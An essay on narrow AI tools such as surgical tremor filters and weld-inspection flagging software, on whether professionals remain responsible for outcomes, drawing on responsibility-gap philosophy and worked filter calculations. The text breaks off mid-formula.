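# Narrow AI Tools in Surgery and Inspection, and Whether the Professional Remains Responsible

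## What narrow AI tools do in professional work

Narrow AI tools take over one small, well-defined part of a professional's work. They steady a surgeon's instruments, mark possible defects for an inspector, or sort scans before a radiologist reads them. The usual view is that responsibility stays with the professional, who makes the final decision.

Surgeons can use a robot to steady their instruments when they stitch together blood vessels less than a millimetre across. Everyone's hands shake slightly, and *Estimation of Physiological Tremor from Accelerometers for Real-Time Applications* describes this tremor as rhythmic and involuntary. *Microsurgery Robots*, a review of the machines used in such operations, puts the tremor of a surgeon holding an instrument at about 182 micrometres, while microsurgery can demand accuracy of 25 micrometres. With the robot, the surgeon still chooses every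 stitch and moves a set of controls, but a computer removes the tremor from the signal before it reaches the instruments.

A weld inspector may have hundreds of X-ray images to review in a ten-hour shift. A program first marks possible cracks in the images. The inspector then studies each mark, decides whether it is a crack or something harmless, and signs the report. In *AI and the Inspector's Eye*, Pepper (2026) imagines a similar scene on an offshore platform in 2030. Software flags a faint irregularity in an attachment that holds up tons of steel, and the inspector recognises it as moisture in a drainage hole catching the morning sun.

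Pepper, a certified inspector writing for the American Welding Society, adds that AI can already recognise weld defects in X-ray images. Robotic surgery is routine. Rosa, the CEO of Intuitive, reports in *From the Desk of Dave Rosa, CEO* over 3.2 million procedures with the company's technology in 2025 and more than 20.4 million since 1997.

### Tools and agents

A narrow tool is a system that does one bounded task within a person's work and sets no goals of its own. Bounded means that an engineer can specify the task's inputs and outputs in advance. A tremor filter takes in the surgeon's hand positions and outputs steadier ones, and an image-marking tool returns the image it was given with marks added. The filter treats the surgeon's movements the same way whether the operation is going well or badly. In AI research, an agent, by contrast, is a system that chooses its actions to achieve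 a goal. An agent with the goal of a successful operation would have to decide where to cut.

The phrase "tool AI" comes from a debate about far more powerful machines. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research organisation that expected advanced AI to behave as an agent. He pointed out that most software does not work that way. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both use the data they have to calculate which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from whatever follows it,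 so Karnofsky thought they could run even a very intelligent system as a tool, and that this would be much safer.

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users and competitors constantly push tools to become agents. Part of the case is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, speeding up the program can at most double the speed of those decisions while the overseer stays. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the machine to catch blunders. By about 2007, on Branwen's account, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games. Branwen also argues that a system learns better if it can choose which data to gather and how long to compute.

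Karnofsky later moved some way towards this view. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once thought the tool-agent distinction was a likely reason why experts were unconcerned about advanced AI, but no longer believed this. The longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds the technical reason that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, may make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in the tool approach.

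The strength of the pressure depends on the field. Trading and chess produce results quickly, and anyone can count them. Surgery has licensing rules, and its outcomes are slower and easier to dispute. Branwen acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters can hold agents back, but surgery still faces some pressure. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) foresees robots that carry out some surgical actions autonomously. Such robots would no longer be narrow tools, although they would work under human oversight and surgeons would still lead the procedure.

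Branwen also says that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. If that is right, the person's part in the work can shrink even when the tool never becomes an agent and stays as narrow as its makers intended.

### Fixed rules and learned models

Many tremor filters are fixed algorithms, with rules written by engineers rather than learned from examples, so they are not AI in the current sense. NeuroArm, a robot for brain surgery, uses a filter that lets slow movements through and blocks fast ones. Surgeons can adjust the cutoff to suit their own tremor, according to *Microsurgery Robots*. The Symani robot, which the FDA (the US Food and Drug Administration) has authorised for stitching vessels between 0.1 and 2.5 millimetres wide, uses an even simpler method. According to the device summary that Innolitics reproduces, it scales down all the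 surgeon's movements, including tremor, by a factor between 7 and 20.

Other filters do learn. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Incremental Broad-Learning-System-Based Approach for Tremor Attenuation for Robot Tele-Operation*, trained a network to predict the tremor so that the system could subtract it, and tested the method in simulation. Some designs combine a rule written by engineers with settings drawn from data. The eye-surgery robot in *Development of Teleoperated Robotic System for Remote Intraocular Microsurgery*, for example, records each surgeon's tremor on a simulator and uses those recordings to set its filtering thresholds.

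The filtering method makes less difference to responsibility than one might expect. *RoboTwin* (2025), which describes a system for operating robots at a distance, points out that a simple threshold filter also suppresses small movements that the surgeon intends, and that brain surgery in particular needs such movements. If a patient is harmed because the instrument failed to make a movement that the surgeon's hand did make, the surgeon's responsibility depends on what philosophers call the control condition and the knowledge condition: whether the surgeon could have changed the outcome, and whether the surgeon could reasonably have known what the filter would do. Both conditions apply whether the threshold came from a formula or from training. The method does affect how easily a surgeon can meet the knowledge condition, because a manual can give a cutoff frequency in one line but can't describe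 a trained network that briefly.

### Where the tool sits

Google Maps displays a route, which the driver can accept or reject. A surgeon cannot accept or reject a tremor filter's corrections in this way, because the robot executes each corrected movement without showing it to anyone first. By Karnofsky's two-step test, the filter looks more like an agent than a tool, even though it is far too simple to pursue a goal. Narrow tools therefore differ in how much say the professional has over their output, and much of the difference depends on where in the work the tool is used.

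An **action filter** alters the professional's movement or command before it reaches the instrument. The surgeon can watch the instrument and respond to what it does, and can sometimes change the filter's settings, but cannot approve the corrections one by one.

**Flagging** tools mark suspicious items, but the professional still examines all the evidence. The FDA published a legal definition of one class of these tools, "medical image analyzers", in the Federal Register (2020), the US government's official journal. These devices direct a clinician's attention to parts of a medical image that may reveal abnormalities, including breast cancer, lung nodules and tooth decay. The definition states that they are not meant to replace review by a qualified radiologist, recommend a diagnosis or sort patients by urgency.

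**Withholding** means that the software sorts the items and the professional examines some of them less, or not at all. Triage software, which moves urgent scans to the front, comes close to this. A scan that the software passes over may wait longer, but a radiologist still reads it. The FDA puts triage software in a separate class, and the rule as FindLaw prints it requires that the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue". According to the summary on Innolitics, one chest X-ray product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, flags images for priority but does not reorder the queue.

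The same software can flag in one workplace and withhold in another. Pepper imagines AI that prescreens a shift's worth of X-ray images and highlights the 3% or so that may need a closer look. Pepper comments that the inspector "is still in charge". The software is flagging if the inspector still examines every image, but withholding if the inspector opens only the highlighted ones. In the second case, a person sees about 9 of every 300 images, and the software alone passes the rest. Pepper does not distinguish between these arrangements, although the time savings that make prescreening attractive come mostly from the second.

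Sensitivity is the share of real defects or diseases that a tool or person detects. The false-call rate is the share of sound items wrongly marked as defective. Medical writers usually give specificity instead, which is the share of sound items correctly left unmarked. The detection threshold is the score above which a tool marks an item. Lowering it catches more real defects but also produces more false calls.

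RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US regulation, lists test results for BriefCase, a triage device that checks chest X-rays for air trapped around the lung. The software flagged 131 of the 139 images with the condition (94.2% sensitivity) and raised false alarms on 44 of the 480 images without it (90.8% specificity). Under the US triage rule, the 8 missed images stay in the queue, where a radiologist may still catch them. If a hospital used the same software to remove unflagged images from the queue, no one would look at those 8, even though the software's sensitivity would be the same.

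### What a signature is for

Professions of this kind use licences or certificates to limit certain work to people who have shown they can do it, and they expect one of those people to sign the result. The signature, or the engineer's seal, shows a client or a court which qualified person takes responsibility for the work. In Pepper's account, the certified inspector confirms what the algorithm has flagged, interprets it and signs.

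American engineers use the term "responsible charge" for what a signature on their work implies. North Carolina's rule, as presented in training material from the state's transportation department (NCDOT), requires engineers who certify work to have direct control over it and full professional knowledge of it. They must use their authority to change or reject the work both during its development and at the end, be able to answer questions about the decisions in it, and accept full responsibility for it. The engineer bears the burden of showing that these requirements were met. Several professionals may certify one piece of work if each notes under the seal which part is theirs.

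In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered the case of an environmental engineer who used AI software to draft a report and a set of design plans. The engineer checked the report thoroughly against professional journals but gave the plans only a cursory review, and the client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in the plans. The board held that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control, though it faulted the engineer for exposing the client's private data and leaving out citations. It held that sealing the plans was unethical because the engineer had not kept responsible charge of them. An engineer who only reviews documents after someone else has prepared them does not meet NSPE's definition of responsible charge.

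Drafting software of that kind does much more than a tremor filter or a crack detector, so the ruling does not apply directly to those tools. No one expects a surgeon to have helped write the filter. But an inspector who sees only the images that software has selected is in much the same position the board objected to, because someone or something else did the earlier part of the work and the inspector judges only the result.

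In an older case, NSPE's *Refusing to Sign/Seal Construction*, the board also found it unethical for an engineer to refuse to sign work that the engineer had directly controlled and supervised. By signing, then, these engineers state how the work was done and promise to answer for it. A professional can make that promise even when the statement is false. Courts may then impose liability, a legal duty to compensate or be punished, based on the signature, but signing does not give professionals control they lacked during the work.

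In July 2026 Congdon argued in *AI in the OR* that surgeons must remain the final decision-makers when they use AI, and quoted one who placed the responsibility "at the end of the day" on the surgeon's shoulders. Congdon also reported that where liability lies when an autonomous system fails "remains unresolved". The surgeon's remark relies on the final-decision argument, which holds that the professional makes the last decision with adequate control and knowledge, and is therefore responsible for what follows. It is usually easy to tell who makes the last decision, but harder to tell whether that person still has enough control and knowledge to answer for the result when a tool has altered the movement, marked the evidence, or left some of it out.

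## What a person must control and know to be responsible

A professional can be responsible for an outcome in one sense but not in another. Suppose a weld inspector examines X-ray images of a steam pipe using software that flags defects. The software does not flag a faint crack in one image, the inspector does not notice it either, and she signs the report. Months later the pipe bursts and scalds a worker.

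### Five senses of responsibility

The inspector helped cause the accident, because she approved the pipe for service. The software's failure to detect the crack was also a cause, and so was the vibration that made the crack grow. Causal responsibility does not imply criticism, and things can have it as well as people.

Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a job. The inspector had a duty to examine the weld and report what she found, and she had it before anything went wrong.

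A professional deserves blame only if she did something wrong and has no good excuse. An inspector who skipped the image to finish her shift early would deserve blame, but one who studied it and missed a crack that no competent person could have seen would not. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call this culpability and tie it to intention, knowledge or control.

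Even a blameless inspector may owe the worker an explanation of what she did and why. Philosophers call this duty accountability or answerability. She or her employer may also be liable, since courts sometimes make people pay for harm that was not their fault.

In *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence* (2019), O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues similarly divide responsibility for surgical robots into accountability, liability and culpability, and find culpability the least clear. A surgeon who accepts responsibility for an operation is probably describing their role and their readiness to answer for it. They don't necessarily deserve blame for every harm.

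### The control and knowledge conditions

Causing an outcome or holding a role isn't enough to make a person blameworthy. In a common version of the requirements, given by Matthias in *The responsibility gap* (2004), the person must also know the particular facts surrounding the action, and be able to decide freely and choose among suitable alternatives in light of those facts. Ignorance excuses only people who could not reasonably have known better, so an inspector can't defend herself by saying she never opened the software's manual.

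The manual matters in Matthias's account because it passes control of a machine from its maker to its user. It specifies what the machine will do, so the user can predict its behaviour and decide how to use it. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode.

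A person may be responsible for an outcome even if they could not have changed it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a neuroscientist who would interfere with a man's brain if the man showed any sign of not performing a certain act. As Kiener retells the case in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the man performs the act on his own and the neuroscientist never interferes. The man had no alternative, yet he seems responsible. A surgeon who cuts the wrong vessel would also seem responsible, even if a faulty robot had been about to cut it anyway.

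To decide whether a person is responsible, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) ask how the person actually came to act. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarises their view. A responsible person has "guidance control", which means that the action comes from the person's own way of deciding, or "mechanism", and that this mechanism responds to reasons. It does so if, in a broad enough range of circumstances, it would recognise strong reasons to act differently and act on them. Someone with severe agoraphobia does not meet this condition, because they may see a person in danger outside, know that they ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house.

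A mechanism is the person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. People do this when they see, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they knowingly chose to rely on it.

Fischer and Ravizza's test describes the inspector's situation better than asking only whether she could have looked harder. Suppose she has fallen into the habit of passing every unmarked image after two seconds. She was free to look longer, so in one sense she could have found the crack. But her decision came from the habit, and a two-second glance may respond to a wide crack and miss a fine one. Her employer could measure this by slipping images with known cracks into her queue. If she missed nearly all the fine cracks, any blame would have to be for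 something earlier, either her letting the habit form or someone setting a pace that required it.

### The final-decision argument

The final-decision argument has three premises:

1. The professional makes the last decision or movement and could have done otherwise.
2. The professional knows enough to judge the tool's contribution.
3. Whoever meets both conditions is responsible, and a tool's help does not lessen this.

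Therefore, the professional is responsible for the outcome.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, defend something close to this as a design rule. They write that in high-risk work such as controlling surgical robots, AI must only support people, who make the final decision. They also say people must understand how the system reaches its decisions and have effective means of intervening. O'Sullivan and colleagues require less. Using the car industry's levels of automation, they call it obvious that the human takes full responsibility up to the level at which drivers take their hands off the wheel but must watch constantly and step in immediately. At that level, a driver can make the final decision only if there is time.

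Premise 1 fails if the professional could not have changed the result in the time and with the means available. An override button alone is weak evidence of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone "in the loop" may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters most, or may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. The best evidence would come from deliberately introducing faults and counting how often professionals stop them. Evidence about the workplace also matters. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on teams of people and drones, warns that operators can keep formal responsibility while losing the practical conditions for interrupting or disagreeing. For example, an inspector whose manager penalises every delay may be unable to use an override in practice.

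Premise 2 fails if professionals cannot tell the tool's good outputs from its bad ones. Researchers could test this by comparing how often people accept the tool's output when it is right and when it is wrong. If they accept both equally often, they are not judging its contribution. Test scores can also mislead people about what a tool has learned. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. A user who had seen only its results on similar photographs would have had no reason to expect errors on photographs of huskies in snow.

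Premise 3 is a moral principle, so a counterexample is stronger evidence against it than a measurement would be. In a well-known philosophical case, a captain orders Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot. If Jim refuses, all the prisoners will die. Jim makes the last decision, understands it and has an alternative. Yet Frances Kamm, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, attributes responsibility for the death to the captain, because he set up the choice. Employers also set up choices, though rarely such terrible ones. An inspector with 400 images and time to examine only 200 properly must either skim them all or leave half unexamined. A defender of premise 3 could exclude forced choices, but the argument would then depend on who set the workload as well as on who made the last decision.

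### Matthias's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one meets the conditions of responsibility, though it seems that someone should answer for it. Matthias introduced the idea for machines that keep learning while in use. One of his examples is an office lift that learns the traffic patterns in its building and adjusts its settings to them. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a great deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed since it left the factory, and the building's operators did not choose its settings. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be held responsible, and that society cannot realistically give such machines up.

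The argument has less force against flagging software whose maker fixes its settings before sale, because the maker can test the same version that the inspector will use. Inspectors also check what the software flags, and people do buy machines to help experts who are already there. Matthias thought such checking impossible in one of his own cases, a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He argued that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert beside it. That objection applies much better to software that withholds images from the expert.

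Gaps also arise without learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that large organisations produced them long before AI, through what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them controls it. Matthias himself allows that some accidents leave nobody responsible and that society shares the cost through taxes and insurance. His example is a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Anyone who accepts this outcome for a Mars vehicle needs a further argument to reject it for a lift.

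### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what would keep a machine's actions under human control even when nobody directs each one. They apply Fischer and Ravizza's account to the whole system of people, software and procedures. They then propose two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if they were different. The husky classifier fails because its output depends on the snow, not the animal. A crack detector that had learned to recognise the scratches on one laboratory's film instead of cracks would fail in the same way. Tracking doesn't require perfection, and the two philosophers accept that people must set a reasonable threshold of reliability for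 each purpose.

*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may fairly hold him or her to account for those effects. The ordinary idea of tracing comes from cases such as drunk driving, in which a driver who can no longer control the car is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink.

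This account makes the last decision much less important. A pilot whose collision-avoidance system fails may be responsible for not having checked beforehand that the aircraft could be flown safely. But pilots must rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, responsibility may trace back to that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give designers a duty to make such checks possible for users.

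Their account can also imply a gap in responsibility where the final-decision argument implies none. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that they must answer but overestimate the weapon. No one person both understands the weapon and accepts being answerable for it. The same split could occur in inspection, even with software that doesn't learn. Suppose the developers know that their software often misses cracks running parallel to the X-ray beam, and trust inspectors to catch them. The inspector makes the final decision and accepts that her signature makes her answerable, but nobody has told her about the weakness.

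Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) note in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the original account of tracking leaves open whose reasons should count. They draw on later work that separates immediate reasons from the broader plans and values behind them. For example, a self-driving car can respond well to every reason to brake or turn while ignoring the driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. An inspection tool set to keep false calls low may serve the manager's wish for speed and the inspector's wish for fewer interruptions, to the detriment of the people who work beside the pipe. The tracking condition doesn't determine which of these reasons the tool ought to serve, so someone has to decide that first.

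### Four gaps, or none

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the debate has treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps:

- A *culpability gap* arises when nobody deserves blame for a harm because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- A *moral accountability gap* arises when people cannot explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software.
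- A *public accountability gap* arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private supplier keeps its software secret.
- An *active responsibility gap* arises when the people who build or use a system are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or are not able or motivated to fulfil it.

After the pipe bursts, the inspector might well deserve blame and still be unable to tell the worker why the software left the crack unmarked. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that this is the general pattern, with AI leaving gaps in accountability and active responsibility but not in culpability. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposing to replace it with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility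 gaps and control misalignments.

Other philosophers deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects both the pessimists who want to halt AI and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, arguing that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technologies. People do adapt their practices, and they have learned to assign responsibility for the acts of companies. But even with flexible practices, people can still blame someone who doesn't deserve it.

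Peter Königs argues that responsibility gaps may occur but need not worry us much. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher even welcomes some of them, because machines could relieve people of choices in which every option does some wrong. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse even when nobody is at fault. Society accepts this if builders have made the risk as low as the technology allows and have protected each person exposed to it.

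Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has yet settled what it means for AI. They add that when nobody can be blamed, designers and users have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and angry people may look for a scapegoat. Their argument about reasonable care is weaker for narrow tools than for AI in general. A crack detector does one task, and its maker can measure how often it fails on a given kind of weld, so it is feasible to set a standard of reasonable care. Companies that have not taken those measurements cannot excuse themselves by saying that AI lacks the settled standards that bridges have.

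### Taking responsibility

Kiener (2022) assumed for the sake of argument that some AI systems create responsibility gaps, and argued that suitably placed people can close them at will by declaring themselves responsible. The obvious objection is that declaring yourself responsible cannot make you responsible. For example, nobody would believe a stranger who announced that she was responsible for a burst pipe.

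In his 2024 paper Kiener responds that some responsibility existed all along. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver owes the family an answer, even if he can only say that he took every care and could not stop in time. He calls this strict moral answerability. A person has it, even without fault or ill will, if they caused or contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

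With an AI tool, many people meet this test: programmers, testers, regulators, managers and users. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility where Matthias saw a gap. The abundance is a problem because a victim can't realistically question everyone, and picking out one person would be arbitrary. Longo observes that in practice the blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the machine. Someone who voluntarily takes responsibility gives others permission to hold them answerable, which removes the unfairness.

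On David Shoemaker's view, the driver is not answerable, because people answer only for what reflects their judgment and nothing in the driver's judgment led to the death. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument and offers his view as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, but ordinary decency might explain those expectations as well. Kiener's account also helps explain why a professional's signature is useful, because the inspector has already promised to answer for the result and nobody has to pick her out afterwards. The promise makes her answerable without making her blameworthy, though it is less voluntary than a declaration after the event, since an inspector who refuses to sign may lose her job.

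### A careful inspector and a tool that fails once

Now suppose the inspector is careful and well informed. Independent tests on welds like those she inspects show that the tool marks 990 of every 1,000 cracks. She has read the results, and she examines every image for the recommended time and reports any odd behaviour by the tool. The tool then misses a faint crack, and she misses it too.

The final-decision argument seems to apply to her, since she made the last decision and was free to reject the weld. Whether she knew enough depends on what premise 2 requires. If she had to know that the tool had failed on this image, she did not know enough, but no one could meet that standard, with or without software. If she only had to know how often the tool fails and look for herself, she did know enough, and it follows that she is responsible. Yet it is hard to say what she should be blamed for.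 The conclusion is believable if "responsible" means that she owes the worker an answer, but not if it means that she did wrong.

Matthias's account does not clearly settle whether the user is responsible for a tool's errors. If a tool misses 10 cracks in 1,000, as its maker said it would, then by his rule about manuals the user has accepted the consequences. But he also writes that statistics do not help to settle responsibility, because a high success rate does not rule out an error. For the cancer program, he suggests that society as a whole accepts a risky technology whose benefits outweigh its risks. He is right that the inspector cannot work out from an error rate which image to distrust, but we can use the rate to judge whether relying on the tool was reasonable, which is a large part of deciding whether she deserves blame.

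On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the system may have been under meaningful human control throughout. It responded to cracks reliably enough for its purpose, and its makers and user understood its limits and their own roles. So an accident for which no one deserves blame doesn't by itself show that people had lost control. This conclusion would change if investigators found that the developers had never tested the tool on this type of steel. The tool might then have failed on every such weld, and the miss would trace back to whoever approved it for that use.

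The inspector resembles the lorry driver, and Kiener's account fits her best. She should not have to accept blame, but it would be wrong for her to tell the worker that the software missed the crack and that the matter is none of her concern. However, Kiener requires the answerable person to have contributed to the harm, and he sets aside the difficult question of omissions. The inspector's failure to see the crack is an omission, but she also acted by signing the report, which allowed the pipe into service.

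### Whether two people can each be fully responsible

Suppose now that both the inspector and a developer were careless. The developer raised the detection threshold to reduce false calls and skipped the tests that would have shown the effect on fine cracks. The inspector glanced at the image while talking on the phone. She would have looked properly if the tool had marked the crack, but a proper look would have revealed it even without the mark. Either of them could have prevented the accident alone.

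Michael Zimmerman, whom Kiener follows, argues that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome, rather than each bearing only a share, and that one person's wrongdoing does not excuse another's. The inspector therefore can't cite the developer's carelessness as a reason why her phone call mattered less, nor can the developer use her carelessness as an excuse.

Sara Bernstein disagrees in part, holding that people are responsible in proportion to their causal contribution. Kiener objects that she confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing the whole of it. If two gunmen fire bullets that are fatal only together, each partly causes a whole death, not half of one. Likewise, an inspector and a developer who both contribute to a pipe bursting each contribute to the whole burst. Kiener accepts that blame may vary with a person's contribution, but the size of that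 contribution is hard to establish. If causing something means making a difference to whether it happens, the inspector and the developer both count as full causes, since the accident would not have happened without both of them. Another theory says that causing something means transferring energy, in which case neither of them caused anything by missing a crack.

Answerability avoids this problem because a person either owes an answer or doesn't. The worker can ask the inspector why she didn't look and the developer why he didn't test, and an answer from one doesn't excuse the other from answering. A court can divide compensation, however, because the worker's losses are a sum of money. Two people can therefore each be fully answerable and fully to blame for the accident while each pays half the compensation. Premise 3 still holds in this case, since the tool's part in the accident doesn't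 reduce the inspector's responsibility. But the argument doesn't protect the developer, because it shows at most that the professional is responsible, not that she is the only one.

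## Filtering a surgeon's hand tremor

A surgeon cannot approve a tremor filter's corrections one by one, so whether the surgeon still meets the control condition depends on how the filter changes a movement and what the surgeon can do about it.

### From the hand to the instrument

In teleoperated surgery, a robot holds the instrument and the surgeon moves a set of controls, which can be beside the operating table or far away. In the animal experiments in *Development of Teleoperated Robotic System for Remote Intraocular Microsurgery*, some surgeons operated on rabbits 600 km away. *A dual-instrument Kalman-based tracker to enhance robustness of microsurgical tools tracking* describes the Symani robot's console, which has a chair, a foot switch and two joysticks for two robotic arms.

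A hand movement typically reaches the patient in these steps:

1. The surgeon moves a handle.
2. Sensors measure the handle's new position, for example as angles at its joints.
3. A computer filters the measurements to remove tremor and scales them down, so that a large hand movement becomes a small instrument movement.
4. The computer calculates how far each motor must turn, and the robot moves the instrument.
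5. The surgeon watches the instrument through a microscope or on a screen and adjusts the next movement.

In eye surgery the instrument enters through a small hole in the white of the eye. The computer must also keep the instrument pivoting around that hole, because a sideways push would strain the eye.

*A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a handle for robotic eye surgery whose sensors take 1,000 readings a second and can detect a movement of about 5 micrometres at the surgeon's grip, which is sensitive enough to pick up tremor. The robot starts to respond within 10 milliseconds. Without some filtering or scaling, a robot that fast and precise would copy much of the surgeon's tremor into the eye.

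### Using frequency to recognise tremor

A computer that receives only handle positions has no direct information about which movements the surgeon intends, so engineers rely on frequency, the number of back-and-forth cycles per second, in hertz (Hz). According to *Estimation of Physiological Tremor from Accelerometers for Real-Time Applications*, hand tremor is strongest between about 6 and 15 Hz, while a surgeon's deliberate movements in microsurgery are almost always slower than 0.5 to 1 Hz. A filter can therefore usually separate the two by treating slow movement as deliberate and fast movement as tremor.

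Published figures for the size of the tremor vary widely. The same paper gives an amplitude of 50 micrometres, and *Magnification‐Invariant Retinal Distance Estimation for Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Laser Aiming Beam* puts the vibration at the tip of a surgical tool at about 100. These may describe much the same tremor, since a hand that moves 50 micrometres to either side covers 100 in all. But Hoxha and colleagues cite a root-mean-square value (a kind of average) of 38 micrometres for retinal surgery, while *Microsurgery Robots* gives one of 182. Surgeons also tend to have less tremor than novices, so a filter setting that suits one person may be too strong or too weak for another.

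### A low-pass filter, worked through

The simplest filter that separates movements by frequency is a first-order low-pass filter. If its cutoff is 3 Hz and the console takes 1,000 readings a second, the computer moves its output about 1.9% of the remaining distance towards the hand's latest position every millisecond. The output follows slow movements closely, but a hand shaking ten times a second reverses direction before the output has gone far.

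The gain is the fraction of a movement's size that gets through. For a movement of frequency f and a cutoff of c,

gain = 1 / √(1 + (f/c)²)

With a 3 Hz cutoff, the gain is 0.95 at 1 Hz and 0.29 at 10 Hz. A deliberate movement at 1 Hz keeps 95% of its size, and a tremor at 10 Hz keeps 29%. The filter also delays what it lets through. With the angle in radians,

delay = arctan(f/c) / (2πf)

which comes to about 51 milliseconds at 1 Hz. *Estimation of Physiological Tremor* cites earlier work showing that delays as short as 30 milliseconds may make people worse at controlling a machine, so this filter may harm the surgeon's performance even as it removes most of the tremor.

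Changing the cutoff does not solve the problem. The table shows three settings, for a tremor of 100 micrometres at 10 Hz.

| Cutoff | Gain at 1 Hz | Delay at 1 Hz | Tremor left after filtering | Tremor left after filtering and 5:1 scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 0.71 | 125 ms | 10 micrometres | 2 micrometres |
| 3 Hz | 0.95 | 51 ms | 29 micrometres | 6 micrometres |
| 6 Hz | 0.99 | 26 ms | 51 micrometres | 10 micrometres |

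A filter with a 1 Hz cutoff removes 90% of the tremor, but it delays deliberate movements by 125 milliseconds and shrinks them by more than a quarter. Raising the cutoff to 6 Hz reduces the delay to under 30 milliseconds but lets half the tremor through.

A delay matters more when the surgeon has to react quickly. In the rabbit experiments, an average of 429 milliseconds passed between a surgeon's command and its appearance on the surgeon's screen, of which the robot arm accounted for about 44. The surgeons still completed every injection, but they were guiding a needle slowly towards a fixed target.

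The last column of the table adds motion scaling of 5:1, so the hand must move 5 mm to move the instrument 1 mm. Scaling shrinks tremor and deliberate movement equally, but the surgeon can compensate by making the deliberate movement five times larger, while the hand tremor stays roughly the same size. Scaling alone would reduce the 100-micrometre tremor to 20 micrometres, with no added delay.

Scaling down the surgeon's hand movements slows the work and reduces the instrument's reach. *RoboTwin* reports a test in which an expert traced a spiral with a robot-held pen. When the hand had to move 1.3 mm for every 1 mm of pen movement, the line was better but took 66 seconds to draw instead of 48.

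### Estimating the tremor and subtracting it

An adaptive filter avoids the low-pass filter's delay by keeping a running mathematical model of the tremor. It calculates the tremor at each instant and subtracts it. Because the model already describes the tremor's rhythm, the computer does not have to wait for a movement to reverse before treating it as tremor.

An older design, the weighted-frequency Fourier linear combiner (WFLC), models the tremor as one wave and continually adjusts its frequency, size and timing to fit the hand. This works well if the tremor has one main frequency. *Estimation of Physiological Tremor* tested that assumption on recordings from six microsurgeons and six other healthy people, who held a stylus still or traced a circle for 30 seconds. Everyone's tremor had several strong frequencies at once, spread over 2 to 5 Hz. With such a tremor, the WFLC's frequency estimate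 keeps changing. The WFLC also needs a separate filter to remove deliberate movement first, which brings back some of the delay.

The band-limited multiple Fourier linear combiner (BMFLC) uses many waves with fixed frequencies and adjusts only how much of each it includes. Its estimate yₖ of the movement at reading k is

yₖ = Σᵣ [aᵣ sin(ωᵣk) + bᵣ cos(ωᵣk)]

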